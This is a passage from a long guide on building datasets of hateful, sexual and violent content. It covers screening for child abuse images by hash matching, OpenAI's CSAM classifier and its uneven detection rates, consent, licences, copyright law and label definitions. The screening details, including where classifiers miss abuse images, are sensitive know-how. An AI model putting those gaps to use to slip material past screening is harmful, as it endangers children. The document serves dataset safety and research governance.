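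The curators of Tiny Images withdrew it in 2020, after journalists covered Prabhu and Birhane's audit, which found slurs among the labels. Other researchers had already taken two smaller datasets from it, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. These became standard teaching material in machine learning and stayed in use after the withdrawal.

LAION-5B was even harder to recall because it contained no images. LAION, a German non-profit, had published a list of more than five billion web links with captions, and each user downloaded the pictures from the linked sites. In 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* reported that the list linked to hundreds of known abuse images. The Observatory's researchers compared digital fingerprints instead of looking at the pictures. The Canadian Centre, which helped to confirm the matches, puts the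 number at over a thousand. The researchers passed the links to child protection bodies in the United States and Canada so that the host sites could remove the images. Developers had already used the dataset to train popular image generators such as Stable Diffusion.

LAION took the dataset offline and in August 2024 published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B. To make it, LAION compared the links and image fingerprints with lists from the Canadian Centre and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes abuse images, and deleted 2,236 links. Many of those were probably dead by then. People who had built smaller datasets from the original version could use the new one to find and delete the same entries.

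Re-LAION-5B is a much safer starting point than the original, but cleaning the list of links doesn't change the image files that people downloaded before 2024 or the models they trained. New downloads may also include illegal images, because a website's owner can put a different picture at the same address. Anyone who builds a dataset from a list of links therefore has to screen the downloaded files.

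A thousand images among five billion is a rate several thousand times lower than NudeNet's, though the ratio is rough because the two searches differed in thoroughness. Such a gap is to be expected when one collection covers the whole web and the other concentrates on sexual pictures. A small dataset of pornography can therefore be a greater legal risk than an enormous general one.

### Screening with lists of known images

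Hash matching, the comparison with fingerprints of known abuse images, can use two kinds of fingerprint. An ordinary cryptographic one changes completely if one pixel changes, so it finds only exact copies. Child protection bodies therefore also use perceptual fingerprints, which stay similar when a picture looks similar. PDQ, a free method from Meta, represents each image as 256 zeros and ones. The comparison is simple:

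distance = number of positions at which the two fingerprints differ

match if distance ≤ threshold

Suppose the threshold is 31. A slightly compressed copy of a listed image might differ in 12 positions and count as a match, while two unrelated pictures would differ in about 128 of the 256 positions. A higher threshold catches more altered copies but produces more false matches.

The software is easy to get, but child protection bodies give the lists only to organisations they trust. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* describes the main routes. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which receives reports of child abuse material in the United States, offers lists to online services. The Internet Watch Foundation has a matching service for eligible small businesses and start-ups, and YouTube offers one for video. A university team may not qualify for any of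 these, but it can ask a body such as the Canadian Centre to check the collection. The Centre recommends that distributors and users of datasets work with organisations able to verify images.

Computing a fingerprint requires the file, at least briefly, and good intentions are not always a defence to possession. A cautious procedure for a new source would be:

1. Ask the creators whether anybody has screened the files, with which lists and when. A check from 2021 will have missed every image that investigators identified later.
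2. Arrange the matching, and get legal advice on it, before the download. If no authorised service will help, leave the source out.
3. Match each file as it arrives, before anybody resizes it, backs it up or shows it to an annotator. Heavy cropping can change a perceptual fingerprint enough to prevent a match.
4. If a file matches, block access to it and report it to the national hotline with its web address and source dataset. Do not open it, forward it or make a copy as evidence. Follow the hotline's instructions on whether to keep or delete the file, because the rules on evidence differ between countries.
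5. Tell the host of the source dataset. Remove the item from every working copy and log the removal without a thumbnail.

The Stanford work on LAION-5B shows that such a search is possible without anybody on the research team looking at the abuse.

A collection with no matches may still contain child abuse images. The lists of known images cover only what somebody has found and verified, so they miss a new photograph, a newly generated image, and an old one that has never reached a hotline. They also don't cover images of adults, so passing the screen is no evidence that the adults shown consented. Covert footage of a thirty-year-old woman will not match, and neither will an intimate picture of an adult that a former partner uploaded.

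### OpenAI's classifier and its model card

For images that no list contains, an organisation can use a classifier that estimates whether a picture shows abuse. OpenAI (2026) released one in November 2026 with a model card, which describes how a model was trained and tested and where it performs poorly. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) calls it the first model card for any CSAM classifier. ROOST, which makes free safety software, is not a neutral judge, because it had campaigned for such cards and connected the classifier to its reviewing tool for the launch. But the results that OpenAI disclosed are still useful, because they are unflattering to its classifier.

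The card has separate parts for definitions, data handling, dataset composition and duplicate removal. Definitions matter because "CSAM" may mean only photographs or also include drawings and generated images, and national laws differ on this. OpenAI reports results for photographs and AI-generated images separately, since a merged label would have hidden a weakness on either kind. The classifier also has a signal for whether an image may be AI-generated.

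OpenAI could not publish its training images or collect them from the web. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) report in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that a partnership with NCMEC let it train and test the classifier on access-controlled material from past cases. Outsiders can read the definitions and scores without receiving any images, but they can't check the labels or run a rival classifier on the same material. The card includes a call for shared, independent testing.

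The classifier detected about 61.3% of abuse images tagged as showing Black children, against 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups in the test. If those figures carried over to a builder's own collection, the screen would miss about 39 of every 100 abuse images of Black children and 10 to 16 of every 100 in the other groups. The abuse images left in the "clean" corpus would then disproportionately show Black children. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that OpenAI depends on data from third parties and that American racial categories don't measure physical appearance, so the cause of the gap is not yet clear. They also expect similar gaps in other classifiers, whose makers publish no such figures. ROOST adds that the classifier performs worse on the youngest children and that OpenAI has not tested it on video.

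False alarms depend on what people upload. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that, in OpenAI's own test on users' images, the new classifier flagged 48% fewer images than the company's existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones. Each flag was therefore about 1.9 times as likely to be right. At fal, an early partner, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse images.

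A dataset builder can tolerate more false alarms than a platform, because a wrong flag loses the builder one picture but may lead a platform to ban an innocent user. It would therefore make sense for a builder to set a low threshold and discard everything above it unseen, but ROOST explains that OpenAI approves only organisations that can review flagged images and report them to NCMEC. Few research groups have trained reviewers, so most would need a partner that has them. A general moderation service would not remove that need, since OpenAI tells developers not to send suspected CSAM to its ordinary moderation model.

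### Does detection research need these images?

The usual defence of nude datasets is that a program cannot learn to detect nudity without examples. Platforms need these programs to find image-based sexual abuse and to spare moderators from looking at it, and if universities gave up the work, only companies with private stocks of images could continue. These are plausible reasons for somebody to have some images, but not for each new team to scrape its own, let alone print or publish them.

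McDonald, Qin and colleagues, the team behind the 153-paper review, suggested in an earlier presentation, *(Mis)use of Nude Images in Research*, that researchers use an existing classifier if they only need to detect nudity. They also advised researchers to leave example images out of papers, never to redistribute the data, and to disclose how they store and delete it. Someone assembling a corpus of violence, pornography and hate could follow this advice by leaving out all sexual images and running an existing nudity detector beside the new classifier.

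But the existing detector may be NudeNet. Using it is better than scraping because it creates no new copies of anyone's pictures, but the user still benefits from images that nobody consented to share, including some of abused children. An old detector may also perform poorly on AI-generated pictures. Checking this requires test images, though far fewer than training does. With 400 nude images, a measured recall of 90% would have a margin of error of about three percentage points. An ordinary research grant could pay 400 adults, or fewer adults for several pictures each, for documented consent, but it could not pay for 700,000 pictures gathered that way.

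A second option is to restrict access. LSPD, a dataset of pornographic images and videos, is available to researchers on request, which may mean signing an agreement or only sending an email. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of AI-made sexual images of real people on 4chan, did not share its data outside the research team. Both arrangements limit the spread of the images, but neither supplies the missing consent. Closed data also makes published results hard to check. A custodian could reduce that problem by running other people's programs on the images and returning only the scores.

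Restricted access is the only lawful option for child abuse images. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) notes that American law forbids companies to test their models with such material, even if it is simulated. *Child Sexual Abuse Datasets*, a review of the data used in this research, says that researchers rely on police collections or on substitutes from related tasks, such as estimating age. It criticises the field for focusing on algorithms and neglecting the diversity and documentation of the data. The substitutes can also shift the consent problem to adult pornography, because a common approach detects such pornography first and then estimates age, which increases the demand for collections like NudeNet.

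Cintaqia and colleagues propose a data trust, a body that would hold nude and sexual images for research on behalf of the people shown. Those people would contribute their images voluntarily, help govern the trust and give ongoing informed consent. Only this proposal deals with consent directly. The trust would still have to verify everyone's age and identity, protect a collection unusually attractive to hackers, and decide what happens to a trained model when a contributor withdraws. Volunteers might also differ from the people whose images circulate without consent, in age or in the kind of pictures they take, so a detector trained on their images could miss some of the most important cases.

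McDonald and colleagues concede that there is currently no better solution than scraping and ask researchers to do it more carefully. The position-paper version of *Stop the Nonconsensual Use of Nude Images in Research* asks the machine-learning community to stop using nude images without consent. The stricter position seems right for an aggregated corpus, because its builders are seldom studying nudity detection itself, can use an existing detector, and would be making another copy of images that earlier teams should not have collected. A specialist group that tests detectors against new kinds of abuse has a better case for using them if it restricts access to the images, reports how it handles them and sets a date for deleting them.

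### People in violent videos and authors of deleted posts

Researchers have paid much less attention to the consent of people who appear in violent footage. *Proposing an Interactive Audit Pipeline for Visual Privacy Research* (2021) warns that scraping can bring in private content showing bystanders or minors, and questions why such projects should escape the ethics review that other studies of people go through. UCF-Crime, for example, includes security footage of assaults and robberies collected from video sites. The camera's owner, the uploader and the victim may be three different people, so permission from the owner and uploader may not cover the victim, who has the most to lose.

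Violent footage can harm victims in some of the same ways as intimate images. Attackers sometimes film a beating to humiliate the victim, and each new copy serves that purpose, whatever the new owner intends. When footage shows someone's death, only relatives are left to object. But some violent recordings, such as those of police misconduct, are of public interest in a way that stolen nude photographs are not. Excluding every clip that lacks the victim's consent would leave almost nothing but sport and acting, which are poor substitutes for real assaults.

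A reasonable compromise is to exclude the footage with the most serious consequences for the people in it, such as sexual assaults, deaths, attacks on children and beatings filmed as humiliation. The builder can blur faces in the rest, keep stills out of papers and give victims a contact address. Faces in the harmless clips have to be blurred too, because otherwise a classifier could use the blur as a source shortcut instead of detecting violence.

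For text, the hardest cases are posts that their authors later delete. A person may regret a remark made at sixteen, or may have quoted a slur while describing abuse and been abused again in response. Publishing only post identifiers, as Tonneau and colleagues did, respects the author's decision to delete, but the dataset loses some kinds of posts faster than others. Hateful posts probably disappear faster than harmless ones, since platforms remove them and suspend the accounts, so two teams that use the same list to download posts a year apart may train on different proportions of hateful posts. Researchers usually can't tell from an identifier that no longer works whether the author or the platform removed the post.

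Copying the text of posts into a dataset preserves them after deletion, but it takes the decision to remove a post away from its author. It may also breach copyright or the platform's terms. A builder can keep a closed copy for testing, publish only identifiers, and check which posts still exist before each new version. The builder should also remove posts that are no longer available from the training files. Researchers should paraphrase examples in their papers, since searching for an exact quotation may reveal the account that posted it.

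## Checking licences and deciding what can be released

A source dataset can pass the checks on consent and illegal images and still contain material that the dataset's creators had no right to share. A licence can only give permission that the licensor has the right to give, so a team that labels other people's YouTube videos can put an open licence on its labels but not on the videos.

### Five layers of rights

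*The Punjabi Geet Toxicity Dataset (PGT-FG)* is a useful example because its creators were explicit about what they could license. They labelled 2,396 segments of about 30 seconds from 397 Punjabi songs on YouTube, marking violence, drug references, profanity and other content. Anyone who wants to train a classifier on one of those segments has five layers to check:

| Layer | Who decides | For a segment of a Punjabi song |
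|---|---|---|
| Copyright in the item | Whoever owns the work | Songwriters, record companies, video producers |
| Platform terms | The platform, by contract | YouTube |
| Dataset licence | Whoever assembled the collection | The research team |
| Licence on the annotations | Whoever wrote the labels | The research team, under CC BY 4.0 |
| Privacy and data protection | The law, and sometimes the person concerned | Artists' names, people visible in the videos |

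CC BY is a Creative Commons licence that allows any use as long as the user gives credit. Here it applies only to the labels and metadata. The team did not publish any lyrics, audio or video.

Longpre, Singh and colleagues found that 71% of the video and 69% of the speech in the datasets they audited came from YouTube. YouTube's terms bar outsiders from crawling the site, even when an uploader has chosen a permissive licence. It is legally unsettled how far platforms can enforce such terms against outsiders.

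A dataset and its annotations often share one licence, but they are distinct. According to *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2023), a dataset can have its own copyright in the United States as a compilation, and the EU gives database makers a separate right. Copying a large part of a collection may therefore need its maker's permission even if every item in it is free to use.

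Labels written by an AI model can also be subject to the model provider's terms of use. OpenAI's models had annotated about 12% of the datasets that Longpre, Mahari and colleagues examined, and the company's terms forbid using its output to develop competing models. It is unclear whether this binds someone who only downloads the finished dataset, or whether a hate-speech classifier counts as a competing model.

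Data-protection law applies regardless of copyright status. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a username, face or voice can be personal data, and information about someone's religion, political opinions or sexual orientation gets extra protection. Collections of hateful posts contain a lot of this information, both about the people who wrote them and about the people they attack. A dataset builder needs a legal basis for holding personal data and a way to find someone's data if they ask for it to be removed.

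### Joining four sources with different terms

Suppose a university wants to combine four sources:

- songs, with labels and links under CC BY but no audio
- memes under CC BY-NC, which rules out commercial use
- comments under CC BY-SA, a "share-alike" licence, which allows commercial use but requires anyone who publishes an adapted version to use the same licence
- video clips with no licence

To keep the example simple, assume that the creators of the memes and comments really held the rights they licensed. With proper credit, these uses remain:

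| Use | Songs | Memes | Comments | Clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-commercial training | Labels only; the audio needs permission or an exception | Yes | Yes | Needs permission or an exception |
| Commercial training | Labels only; the audio needs permission or an exception | Needs permission or an exception | Yes | Needs permission or an exception |
| Publishing the items | No | Yes, non-commercially | Yes; adaptations under CC BY-SA | No |
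| Publishing the labels | Yes | Yes, non-commercially | Yes; adaptations under CC BY-SA | Needs permission |

The university could merge the song labels with the memes and publish the result under CC BY-NC, or merge the labels with the comments and publish under CC BY-SA. It can't merge all three into one adapted work, because an adapted version of the memes must not allow commercial use, and the share-alike terms on the comments forbid adding that restriction.

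The usual solution is to keep each source in its own folder with its own licence. This makes the corpus a collection of separate works rather than one adaptation, although the boundary is not always clear. Rewriting comments as questions and answers for a chatbot looks more like adaptation than copying them unchanged. Where the EU's database right applies, a new database that includes a substantial part of a share-alike one can also count as an adaptation under CC BY-SA 4.0.

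A more cautious university would publish only its label mapping and a script that downloads each source from its original host and builds the corpus on the user's machine. Each user would then be responsible for following the original terms. The university would leave out the clips until their creators answered an email asking for a licence.

If the university later decides to sell its classifier, the safest course is to retrain it without the memes. It can do that only if it has recorded the source of each item.

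### The licences behind one hate-speech corpus

Edman, Dementieva and Fraser (2026), in *From Specialization to Generalization*, faced this problem on a larger scale. They joined English hate-speech datasets to train a language model and listed the licence of each in an appendix. Their text counts 36 datasets, but the appendix lists 35, whose training items add up to the stated total of 649,761. Grouping the entries gives this picture:

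| Licence listed | Datasets | Training items |
|---|---:|---:|
| CC BY | 13 | 205,091 |
| CC0 (all rights waived) | 3 | 181,458 |
| MIT or Apache (permissive software licences) | 6 | 98,214 |
| CC BY-NC | 4 | 91,381 |
| Unknown | 1 | 25,825 |
| GPL (a software licence with share-alike terms) | 2 | 13,765 |
| OpenRAIL++ (forbids certain uses) | 1 | 11,927 |
| CC BY-SA | 1 | 10,521 |
| "Open Access" | 1 | 5,817 |
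| Research only | 3 | 5,762 |

Edman and colleagues plan to release the combined dataset for research only, under the strictest licence, because they say all the licences support public access. That works for the non-commercial and research-only sources if their terms allow redistribution. It doesn't work for the GPL and CC BY-SA sources if the combined dataset is an adaptation, because those licences don't allow added restrictions such as a research-only condition. For the source listed as "Unknown", the appendix shows no permission to redistribute. Dropping every dataset below the first three rows would avoid these conflicts, at least according to the listed licences, and still leave 484,763 items, or 75% of the corpus.

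But the entries need checking. For two datasets, SWAD and NewsHate, the link beside the licence leads to a research paper, so the licence may cover the paper instead of the data. For Jigsaw, which supplies a quarter of all the training items, the reference is to a 2017 competition on toxic comments, but the licence link leads to a different Jigsaw competition. The 2017 comments came from Wikipedia, whose contributors write under a share-alike licence, so a CC0 label on the dataset can't waive their rights. At least nine of the 13 CC BY datasets contain tweets, whose writers did not choose CC BY either.

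### How often licence labels are wrong

Longpre, Mahari and colleagues checked the licences of 1,858 text datasets in 44 popular collections. They traced each dataset to its creators and compared the terms they found with the licence labels on three websites that host or list datasets. The sites gave no licence for 69% to 72% of the datasets. After tracing, about 30% still had no known licence.

The audit found that the licence labels were too permissive for 29% of the datasets on GitHub, 27% on Hugging Face and 16% on Papers with Code. These percentages include cases where a site listed no licence but the creators had restricted use. A missing licence would prompt a careful builder to check, so it is less dangerous than a label that allows commercial use when the creators did not. Of the 432 datasets that the audit classed as non-commercial or academic-only, Hugging Face labelled 122 (28%)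 as allowing commercial use, GitHub 58 (13%) and Papers with Code 7 (2%). Some of these cases are debatable, since the audit counted OpenAI's terms as a non-commercial restriction.

Many of the errors arose because people took the licence on a project's code to be the licence on its data. A builder can avoid this by following much the same procedure as the auditors:

1. Collect every licence statement from the paper, the code repository and the hosting page.
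2. Set aside any that cover only the code, and accept a label on a hosting page only if the dataset's creators put it there.
3. Record whether the licence allows commercial use, requires credit and has share-alike terms. If several licences apply, use the strictest answer to each question.

When Longpre, Singh and colleagues extended the audit to 3,916 text, speech and video datasets, they also checked the terms of the websites and AI models that had supplied the content. Only 32% of the video datasets had a non-commercial licence, but 99% of the hours of video came from datasets with a non-commercial restriction on at least one source. For 65% of the video hours, the dataset's own licence was permissive or missing even though a source had such a restriction. For speech, 78% of the hours came from datasets with a restricted source, and 55% had this mismatch between licence and source. Because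 a few enormous datasets have a large effect on percentages of hours, these figures can't be read as percentages of datasets.

#### Tracing licences through several generations

A source may combine older datasets. Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Do Not Trust Licenses You See*, built a program that searches the web for everything a dataset used, then for everything those components used, and so on. Starting from 3,612 popular datasets, it found 17,429 datasets, websites, AI models and software tools. Of these, 2,852 were datasets whose own terms allowed commercial use, but the program rated only 605 of them (21%) as safe enough for that use after taking their components into account.

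The program scores each component from 1 (high risk) to 5 (low risk) on criteria such as permission to modify the data and limits on where people may use it. It then combines the scores:

aggregate score = sum over criteria of (weight × lowest score of the dataset or any of its components)

Suppose a corpus scores 5 on both of those criteria, one of its sources scores 2 for modification and 5 for territory, and another scores 4 and 1. The corpus then gets the lowest score on each criterion, 2 and 1, which is worse overall than either source. This is sensible, since a user has to comply with the restrictions on every part of the corpus. But the 21% is based on a risk scale that the team designed, and no court has ruled on these datasets.

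The team also compared its program with five lawyers on 216 datasets. The score was the number of correct entries divided by the number of entries on either the answer or the reference list, so omissions and false entries both lowered it. The program scored 81% for finding components and 96% for finding licence terms, while the lawyers scored 64% and 88%. The program took about a minute and cost $0.29 per dataset, against 40 minutes and $207 for a lawyer. At that rate, a lawyer's review of 20 sources would cost about $4,000. A builder could let a program draft the list of components and pay a lawyer to check only the doubtful cases, but neither the program nor the lawyer is reliable enough to guarantee a complete list.

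#### Conditions that disappear

Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust the Label*, traced 232,270 chains from a dataset on Hugging Face, through a model, to an application on GitHub. In 62.3% of them, at least one of the three had no declared licence. Among chains with a licence at every stage, share-alike terms carried through to the application in 4.7% of cases, compared with 95.1% for permissive licences. One model, used in 1,656 applications, was labelled with a permissive licence even though nine of its 21 listed training datasets had no licence and three had share-alike terms.

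Counting chains gives popular datasets a lot of weight, because one dataset can start thousands of chains. A missing share-alike label also does not prove a breach, because it is still unclear whether a trained model is an adaptation of its training data. A dataset that contains modified copies of another dataset's items is much more clearly an adaptation.

Even a correctly labelled dataset may lack the licence text or copyright notice that a builder needs to comply with its licence. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, checked 1,015 datasets labelled with common permissive licences, which require users to pass on both. The full licence text was missing from 96.5% of them, and only 2.3% had both the text and a notice. The creators would probably not object to the use, but it is still worth asking them to add the missing files.

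Researchers disagree about how to treat datasets with no licence. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues argue that the creators have imposed no conditions, so a developer can often treat the data as commercially usable, depending on the country and how much risk the developer will accept. Jewitt, Li and colleagues point out that without a licence the creators keep all their rights. The second view is the safer basis for a public release, because creators who haven't stated a licence haven't given anyone permission to redistribute their work, even if they are unlikely to complain.

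### What copyright law allows without a licence

Training on copyrighted works in the EU generally requires copying them, which is illegal without a licence or a specific exception (Verfassungsblog, 2025). The 2019 Directive on Copyright in the Digital Single Market has two exceptions for text and data mining (the automated analysis of large amounts of material). Article 3 lets research organisations copy works for scientific research if they have lawful access to them. Article 4 extends this to everyone, including companies, unless the rights holder has opted out. In 2024 the Hamburg Regional Court ruled that the research exception covered a photograph LAION had downloaded while building a dataset.

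Both articles cover copying for analysis, but not publishing the copies. A university may therefore be allowed to train on the unlicensed clips in the earlier example but not to release them.

It is still unclear how far Article 4 covers training AI models. In *Like Company v Google Ireland*, a case about a chatbot and a news publisher, a national court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether training a language model counts as reproduction and whether Article 4 permits it, according to the European Commission's IP Helpdesk (2026). Digital Policy Alert, a policy tracker, reports that the Court's Advocate General said in an opinion on 3 November 2026 that a chatbot's real-time reuse of press articles may infringe publishers' rights. Such opinions don't bind the Court, which has yet to give judgment. Its answer on training could matter a great deal for this kind of work, but the question of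 reusing articles matters little because a classifier returns only a score.

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting copyright opt-outs and to publish a summary of their training content. A model that only detects violence is too narrow to count as general-purpose. But a company that adds an aggregated corpus to the training data of a general model will have to describe that data, which would be easier if the corpus's builder kept good records.

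The United States has no specific exception for data mining, so developers rely on fair use, which courts decide case by case. Jewitt, Li and colleagues recount that in *Bartz v. Anthropic* a federal court held that training on books was fair use but that acquiring and keeping pirated copies was not. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, and a judge approved the deal in July 2026. The way a dataset builder obtained its copies can therefore matter as much as how it used them.

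Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues contrast two other decisions from 2025. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the judge found, on the evidence before the court, that training a language model on books was fair use. In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, the judge rejected the fair use defence of a company that had used a legal publisher's editorial material to build a competing research tool. Both are trial-court rulings, so they don't settle the question for other courts.

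The *Ross* case is the more worrying one for dataset builders, because copying somebody's labelled dataset is more like copying editorial material than training on novels. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues made a similar argument in 2023. Training on a novel serves a different purpose from the one the author wrote it for, which favours fair use, but people make labelled datasets specifically to train models, so training on one without permission is harder to defend.

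### Files, links, features or annotations

Releasing the files is best for science because everyone trains and tests on the same items, and anyone can check a doubtful label. But release requires permission at every layer, and nobody can recall the copies. It suits material that the builder created or that its authors knowingly licensed.

Releasing links or post identifiers avoids distributing copies and lets authors withdraw their posts, but the dataset shrinks over time. The Punjabi project downloaded 465 of the 620 songs on its list. Because the losses also include failed downloads and videos that turned out to be the wrong song, they don't measure how fast links die, but they show that even the team that compiled a list of links can end up with far fewer usable files.

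As with deleted posts, dead links can change the balance between classes. Suppose a dataset starts with 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless videos, and each year 20% of the remaining harmful links and 5% of the harmless ones stop working. After three years, 512 harmful and 857 harmless videos are left, and the harmful share has fallen from 50% to 37%. The builder can check the links regularly and publish how many still work for each class and source. A fingerprint of each original file also lets users confirm that they have the same version. This matters for short segments, because an uploader who trims the start of a video shifts every later timestamp.

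A third option is to release features, which are numbers that a model has computed from each item. Others can train a small classifier on them without seeing or storing the violent or hateful material, but they can't check the labels or recompute the features with a better model. Features can still raise privacy and copyright problems, because those computed from a face may identify a person, and those computed from a short text may be enough to reconstruct much of its wording. A builder should test for both risks before publishing them.

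Releasing only annotations carries the least copyright risk, since the builder usually wrote them. The Punjabi team's main file has 21 fields, including the start and end of each segment, the artist and title, the labels, an uncertainty flag and the YouTube address. The release leaves out the songs, and without them the labels are useful only for statistics, so anyone who wants to train a classifier has to obtain the music separately and deal with YouTube's terms and the owners' copyright.

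The team could have released each annotator's labels at no extra copyright risk. Four people independently labelled 158 of the segments, but the public file contains only the combined result. A two-two tie was recorded as "toxic", so users can't distinguish it from a unanimous decision. Individual labels take up almost no space and belong to the people who made the dataset, so a builder should publish them unless doing so could identify an annotator.

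For most aggregated corpora, a mixed release makes sense. The builder can publish files where the rights are clear, links and labels where the source permits this, and only the source's name and a build script for the rest.

### What to put in a provenance record

For the clip of the stunt rehearsal outside the railway station, a usable provenance record would look like this:

| Field | Entry for the clip |
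|---|---|
| Identifier | A permanent number and a fingerprint of the file |
| Origin | Platform, web address and original title, "Stunt rehearsal" |
| Dates | Upload, download and latest link check |
| Position | Seconds 42 to 52 of the original video |
| Source dataset | Name, version, creators and any older dataset it came from |
| Copyright in the item | Held by the bystander; no licence found |
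| Platform terms | Saved copy of the terms on the download date |
| Dataset and annotation licences | Research use only; saved text, link and who attached it |
| People and screening | Two identifiable men, consent not sought; date and result of the screen for illegal images |
| Original label | "Fight", by two votes to one for "play-fighting" |
| Label in the corpus | "Violence", with the version of the label mapping |
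| Changes | Cut to ten seconds, sound removed |
| Permitted use and release | Non-commercial research; no public copy of the clip |

Some of this information is personal, so the builder should keep the full record private and publish a version without names or other identifying details.

Much of the record is the same for every item from a source, so the builder can store the licence, creators and platform terms once per source dataset and give each item a reference to that entry. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues propose structured summaries called Data Provenance Cards. Users can search and filter the cards, and a builder joining datasets can append their cards to one another. Jewitt, Li and colleagues point to two standards, SPDX 3.0 and CycloneDX, that can describe a whole chain of datasets, models and applications, but no tool yet fills them in automatically.

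A spreadsheet is enough for a small corpus if the builder fills it in while collecting the data. Reconstructing the information years later may be impossible, because the post, the hosting page and the original terms may have changed or disappeared.

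## Mapping different definitions onto one set of labels

Each source dataset comes with its own labels, and the builder has to decide which of them become "hate", "sexual content" or "violence" in the aggregated corpus. Two datasets often use the same word for different things, so a wrong decision can mislabel thousands of items at once, even if the original annotators followed their rules.

### Hate speech, offensive language and toxicity

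*Hate speech* usually means an attack on people because of a characteristic such as race, religion or sexual orientation. *Offensive language* typically also covers swearing and insults that don't target a group. Jigsaw, the Google unit behind several large sets of labelled comments, defines a *toxic* comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave the discussion. Calling another user an idiot is therefore toxic and probably offensive, but it isn't hate speech.

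Researchers also disagree about hate speech itself. Khurana, Nalisnick and Fokkens (2025), in *DEFVERIFY*, compared the definitions behind six widely used English datasets:

| Dataset | Possible targets | Slurs | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talat and Hovy | Minorities, with a focus on racism and sexism | One racist or sexist slur is enough | 12% racist, 20% sexist, 68% neither |
| Davidson | Any group; none named | A slur alone is not enough | 6% hate, 77% offensive, 17% neither |
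| Founta | People attacked over race, religion, disability, gender and so on | Not mentioned | 5% hateful, 27% abusive, 14% spam, 54% normal |
| Measuring Hate Speech | Groups defined by eight characteristics, including dominant groups | Not mentioned | 26% hate, 74% not hate |
| Dynamically Generated Hate Speech | Marginalised groups; men, white people and heterosexuals excluded | Included | 54% hate, 46% not hate |
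| HateXplain | Listed groups, including men, white people and heterosexuals | Not mentioned | 30% hate, 27% offensive, 39% normal, 5% undecided |

A post that calls all men trash can be hate speech in HateXplain, which lists men among its target groups, but not in Dynamically Generated Hate Speech, whose guidelines exclude them. A builder who merges the two datasets without changing the labels may train the classifier on opposite labels for the same sentence.

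A slur used by a member of its target group is even harder to map. Suppose a Black user greets a friend with a word that would be a racial slur from a stranger. Under Talat and Hovy's rules, the word is enough to make the tweet offensive. Davidson and colleagues gave everyday use among African Americans as an example of why such words are not always hate speech, and they told annotators to consider the context, but an annotator could still choose "offensive" for the greeting. The Slur Corpus, one of the datasets combined in *MetaHate* (Piot, Martín-Rodilla and Parapar, 2024), has a separate label for these uses, "appropriation". The greeting could therefore have three different labels in an aggregated corpus, each correct under its own dataset's rules.

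Platforms' definitions of hate speech differ as well. *xList-Hate* (Girón, Miralles and colleagues, 2026) compares several companies' policies. Reddit's policy refers to marginalised or vulnerable groups, Meta's covers anyone attacked over a protected characteristic, and X's includes caste, age and disease in its list of characteristics. Many datasets don't use a general definition. Of the 28 that Bäumler and colleagues reviewed, only eleven are meant to capture hate speech as a whole, while others cover a part of it, such as sexism.

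### Nudity and pornography

Nudity depends on what a picture shows, while pornography also depends on the picture's purpose. A photograph of a mother breastfeeding may show a bare breast but has no sexual purpose, so a nudity detector should flag it and a pornography detector should not. Meta's rules on adult nudity have long restricted pictures of female nipples but made an exception for breastfeeding, so on Facebook the photograph can count as nudity and still be allowed. YouTube's rules depend on whether explicit material is meant to be sexually gratifying. A video of clothed people having sex may also be pornographic without showing any nudity.

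Annotators can apply a list of visible body parts more consistently than a test of purpose, because they have to infer purpose, often from a cropped picture without its caption. But purpose is closer to what most operators want to act on. Some researchers leave the definition open. *VModA* describes a system that checks images against written rules, but its rule on pornography bans "any pornographic materials" without defining them, so the definition depends on the model and may differ between models.

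It is safer to record exposed body parts, sexual activity and setting (such as medical care or breastfeeding) as three separate labels. An operator can then combine them to fit either definition. If a source has only the label "NSFW", somebody has to look at the pictures again to recover this information, which means showing intimate images to more strangers.

### Fighting, violence and gore

A fight takes place between people, while violence can also include arson or a shooting. Gore is visible injury, whatever caused it. It may appear without violence, as in a photograph of surgery, and it is absent from some violence, such as a hard shove.

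Datasets and commercial tools define violence differently. RWF-2000 counts explosions as violence, and so does Amazon's image-moderation service, whose "Violence" category includes "Explosions and Blasts". A dataset of protest images that *VModA* uses covers assault, vandalism, looting and arson, and gives each image a score from 0 to 1 instead of a label. The builder therefore has to choose the score at which an image counts as violent, which *VModA* sets at 0.6.

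A boxing match counts as violence under a rule that covers any visible fighting, but not under one that covers only assault, because the boxers consented. Serrano Gracia and colleagues followed the broader rule when they counted punching and sumo as fights. Their labels may suit a video app for small children, but a security system trained on them could raise a false alarm when someone walked past the camera with a punchbag workout playing on a screen.

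It is similarly unclear whether a gore label should cover fake blood, such as a wound in a film. *VModA* reviewed 43 images from a dataset of bloody scenes that its system had classed as normal, and judged that 30 of them should not have been labelled "blood". Many showed red pigment or horror-themed visuals. That judgement is right if the label means real blood, but not if it means anything that looks like blood, which is what upsets many viewers. *VModA*'s own rule bans images that "depict bloody acts", which arguably includes a film wound.

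#### Swapping the rules on bullying and protest images

*VModA* includes a direct test of how much a definition matters. The system gives a vision-language model, which processes pictures and text together, an image and a rule, and the model decides whether the image breaks the rule. The team took 300 frames from 15 videos of school bullying, all of which counted as violations. The bullying rule banned violence, bullying, physical altercations and aggressive behaviour "in a school setting or involving students". The team then replaced it with the rule for protest images, which banned violence and violent acts intended "to shock or disgust viewers". The images stayed the same, but all four models, which date from 2024, flagged far fewer of them:

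| Model | Flagged under the bullying rule | Flagged under the protest rule |
|---|---:|---:|
| MiniCPM-V | 78% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-VL | 73% | 56% |
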